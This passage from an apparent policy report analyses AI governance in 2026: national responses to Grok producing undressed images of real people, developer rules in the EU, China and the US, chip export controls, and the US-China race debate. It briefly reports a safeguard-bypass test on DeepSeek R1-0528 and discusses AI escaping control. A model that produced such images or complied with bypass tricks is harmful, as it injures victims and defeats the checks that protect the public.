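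X's first remedy was weak. In early January, Grok's account began telling users that only paying subscribers could make images, but others could still make them through a separate tab (Engadget, *UK regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X over CSAM scandal*). Over the weekend of 10 January, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, and the Philippines followed. Within days, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to undress them, according to *Indonesia and Malaysia Ban X’s Grok After Backlash Over Creating Undressed Images* (Abo Marq, 2026).

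All three countries later lifted their blocks. Indonesia did so last, after X set out specific steps to prevent misuse. Indonesia also warned that it would block Grok again if it found further violations. Social Media Today judged at the time that X's new restrictions only partly worked.

Britain acted more slowly but threatened a larger penalty. Its media regulator, Ofcom, asked X for an explanation in early January, found the answer unsatisfactory and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*). Ofcom could fine X up to 10 per cent of its qualifying global revenue, and a court could block the site, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). Nine months later, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case.

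India and the European Union opened investigations too. The EU also banned "nudification" tools from the first week of December 2026, almost a year after the scandal. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The question is fair because hardly anyone defends such images, and a regulator that can't act quickly against them is unlikely to do better with subtler harms, such as a chatbot that flatters its users.

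X gave way while the blocks were in force, but it also faced the British threat that week, and Engadget reports that Britain had discussed a joint response with its allies. We therefore can't tell which government's pressure worked. Several governments acting together probably achieved more than any one could have alone.

A block also can't stop people abroad from making abusive images of a country's residents. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 such images a day, the country has 5 per cent of the users, and 80 per cent of images show somebody from the user's own country. Residents then make 50 images a day, 40 of them showing other residents. Foreigners make the other 950, of which 190 show people from outside the user's country, and about one in 20 of those, or roughly 10, show the country's residents. A perfect block prevents the 40 but not the 10, so it removes about four fifths of the harm to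 residents and is well worth having.

### What the law requires of developers

Rules for the developers themselves differ more than the responses to Grok did. The table compares the main ones as of December 2026.

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | AI Act (2024) | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | No federal law on frontier AI; California's SB 53 (2025) |
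| Applies to | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | AI services for the public in mainland China | Models above 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
| Main duties | Test for severe risks and reduce them, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents | Follow content rules; services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
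| Penalties | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover; the European Commission can have a model withdrawn | Regulators can suspend the service | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The Chinese measures are strict about what the public sees, but they exempt developers that don't offer their systems to the public, so a Chinese company could train a dangerous model for its own use without breaching them. European law puts more weight on severe accidents and misuse. It also applies to American developers that want European customers. A frontier model costs so much to train that few companies would make a separate one for Europe, so people elsewhere benefit from the tests that European law requires.

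American federal law requires the least of AI developers. Members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI by 4 December, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

### Nineteen days without two models

A US executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's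 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and treats the result as licensing in practice.

This was by far the quickest and most complete intervention of the year. The Commerce Department could act on the developer directly, while Indonesia could only block its own residents' access and Ofcom had to investigate. If either model had been about to cause a disaster, that speed might have mattered a lot.

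The same power could be misused. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials are guarding against a dangerous model or putting pressure on a company they dislike. Anthropic had particular reason to wonder which, because it was fighting the Pentagon in court that summer.

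Foreign businesses that had built products on either model lost access to it for 19 days and had no say in the decision. A government can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that this gives governments control. Grogan wrote in March about the Pentagon's dispute, but the June withdrawal is a better example. Grogan also notes that most of the leading open reasoning models in early 2026 came from China. A country that fears Washington will cut it off may therefore end up with a Chinese model, along with whatever slant on Taiwan its training gave it.

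### How harm gets round a border

Open weights are the hardest thing to stop at a border, so weaker safeguards in one region affect every other region. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of last year. Anthropic competes with these companies, and R1-0528 is an old model, but a later outside assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had similar results.

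Companies can also sell or rent services across borders. xAI didn't need an office in Jakarta to offer Grok to Indonesians. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres, on American chips that the United States does not allow into China. This is the clearest case of developers escaping a rule by going elsewhere, though they moved only the computing work and stayed in China themselves. Gulf states that compete to host data centres could also help developers avoid safety rules, though they have so far mainly advertised cheap energy and capital.

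American assistants are not officially available in mainland China, which limits how many people an American owner can influence. But it also leaves Chinese users without an alternative if all the permitted assistants follow the same content rules. Asking a rival's chatbot helps little when one government influences all the rivals.

Governments may also weaken their rules because they fear losing to countries with looser ones. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite this fear. The two-firm table near the start of this report also applies to two governments, except that nobody can fine two superpowers for hurrying, as a regulator can fine two firms.

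### What chip controls achieve

The United States has tried to slow Chinese developers by restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. These controls have clearly limited China's own chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

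The 2028 figure comes from multiplying two gaps between Nvidia and Huawei. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's output would then be 1/(11 × 9), or about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would have 11 times as much memory and reach about 11 per cent. China is catching up in making memory, where Nvidia's advantage was 73-fold in 2026, but is falling further behind in the chips themselves.

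Smugglers have undone part of this. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. Trade records offer some support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

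Washington has loosened the controls too, by allowing some conditional sales of Nvidia's H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million of these chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. If 660,000 is a third of China's total, the total is about two million, and three million H200s would have more than doubled it.

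Epoch AI noted in April that US rules also generally allowed Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is too recent to have had a measurable effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these chips entirely.

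People in the industry disagree about how much the controls matter. In 2025, a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome them (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*), but Huawei sells chips and has an incentive to say so. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". This buyer's account seems more reliable than Huawei's, and Moonshot's reported fears are consistent with it.

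Still, the controls have held back China's models much less than its hardware. China has about a seventh of America's computing power, yet Moonshot was only about four months behind OpenAI this summer. Talent, distillation and rented chips made up for much of the shortfall. The new rule closes one of these routes, so the next year should test the controls better than the last four did.

Slower Chinese progress would give defenders more time before dangerous capabilities appear in open-weight models. It would do nothing about the models already in circulation, and it would not make the American developers slow down.

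### Anthropic's case for a long lead

Anthropic published *2028* in May to argue for tighter controls. Its central claim is that democracies should build the most advanced AI first, because those who build it will shape the rules for its use. Like Davidson and colleagues, the company fears that AI could replace the people rulers depend on, in this case for surveillance and repression. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitored communications, and says China's exports of such tools have helped autocrats elsewhere.

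The paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, most of the world uses it, and Washington can bargain with Beijing over safety from a strong position. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for this by adopting AI faster in its economy and army, and sells cheap systems across the poorer parts of the world.

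Anthropic admits that a close race would be bad for safety and would make governments hesitate to regulate. It sees a long American lead as the remedy, and says it supports safety talks with Chinese experts whether or not the race is close.

ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's confidence to religious belief and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence. The charge is partly unfair, since Anthropic's paper does answer the objection that a chip shortage will drive Chinese laboratories to invent better methods. Anthropic replies that finding better methods also takes a lot of computing power. But the paper says little about Anthropic's own interest, and the company stands to gain a great deal if its rivals can't buy chips.

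The bigger weakness is that a lead over China wouldn't end the race between American companies. If Moonshot and DeepSeek disappeared, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta would still be competing with one another. Gan's and Polborn's models both suggest that removing some rivals while several remain does little for safety.

A long lead also has dangers. If AI made research four times as fast, a lead of 12 to 24 months would equal four to eight years of progress at the old pace. A gap that large might well be a decisive strategic advantage, even though Anthropic says the contest has no finish line. In the invented example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader more than 16 months ahead did not want to slow down and let its follower catch up. A leader that far ahead might use its position to negotiate, as Anthropic expects, but it would no longer need to.

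### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should avoid provoking a race at all, because it might lose, the race might lead to war, or both countries might lose control of what they build.

A race could lead to war in several ways. It would push armies to automate, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. Neither side could count the other's AI as it can count missiles, so both might expect to win. And if one seemed about to gain a permanent advantage, the other might attack to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would readily bomb a nuclear power's data centres, and they cite James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. But leaders who wrongly believed their weapons were vulnerable might still fire first. Taiwan makes this worse because it is both disputed territory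 and the source of the chips.

They consider loss of control the new danger. A race leaves less time for safety research, makes cooperation harder and encourages secrecy. The least cautious project may decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects trying to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

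They also reject the argument that America should race now and spend its lead on safety later. That plan depends on China letting itself fall hopelessly behind without attacking, and on Washington using the lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. A monopoly on superintelligence might also tempt an American leader to become a dictator, the same danger Davidson and colleagues describe.

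Whether all this applies depends on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, "at any rate in public", and they see none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They add that talk of a race comes mostly from the United States, often from companies with something to gain. Even American policy is inconsistent, since a government determined to win would be unlikely to sell H200 chips to China. They worry that the talk could still start a race if Beijing came to believe it.

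Anthropic disagrees, citing the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has spent on AI and chips and the Chinese army's purchases of DeepSeek's models. But these facts are consistent with wanting useful AI everywhere as well as with wanting superintelligence first. Anthropic describes Beijing's main programme, AI+, as an effort to get AI into the economy and the state. On the public evidence, China is competing hard in AI but may not be in the race that Rendall and colleagues fear most. Secret plans, if China has any, could change that judgment.

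### What China says about itself

China's official documents combine ambition with calls for cooperation. The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that AI should always remain under human control and that every country has an equal right to develop it. It also opposes exclusive blocs and barriers that obstruct other countries' progress.

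The last point is self-interested, because the most important barriers are the American chip controls. A government that expected to be ahead might be less willing to share. But the commitment to human control restricts Beijing if others hold it to its word, and it also suits the Communist Party, which dislikes anything it can't control.

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have gone further than their government. In Beijing in 2024, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Western colleagues such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed it. Yao and Zhang are senior advisers to Bengio and colleagues' report, and China has a nominee on the report's expert panel. These scientists don't speak for the Communist Party, and Anthropic is right that concern among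 Chinese researchers has yet to produce safety practices like those of American laboratories. But their statement shows that an agreement to limit automated AI research would find informed supporters on both sides.

### Which harms stop at a border

National restrictions work best against harms that a product does to its own users. A country can ban a manipulative companion app, require honest labels on advertisements or block a chatbot that recommends payday loans, and most of its people will be safer whatever other countries do. Low use also limits the damage a flattering chatbot can do, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Grok's images were harder to contain because the victims and the users could live in different countries, but blocking Grok still helped.

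Governments mostly use censorship and surveillance within their own borders, but the people there are still harmed, and other governments can buy the tools. An AI-enabled coup would also begin in one country. If that country were the United States, which has most of the world's computing power, the coup's leaders might gain control over other countries too.

Cyberattacks cross borders easily, since an attacker in one country can rent a server in another. A region can still reduce the damage by repairing its own software quickly, which protects its hospitals even if no other region does the same.

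A region can do little on its own to protect its people from an engineered pathogen that spreads everywhere. Suppose the world has 20 regions, each with a 1 per cent chance a year that somebody there releases such a pathogen. The chance of at least one release in a year is 18.2 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). If one region makes a release on its own territory impossible, its people's risk falls only to 17.4 per cent. If all 20 halve their own chance of a release, the risk falls to 9.5 per cent. A superintelligent system that escaped its developer's control would present the same problem, and so would a war between the two leading powers.

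A region protects itself from these harms more by making others safer than by being strict at home. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet accident. They think countries should share ways of aligning AI for the same reason. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a lock on a missile mainly prevents a launch that nobody in charge wants, while better alignment methods would also give a malicious owner a more obedient system.
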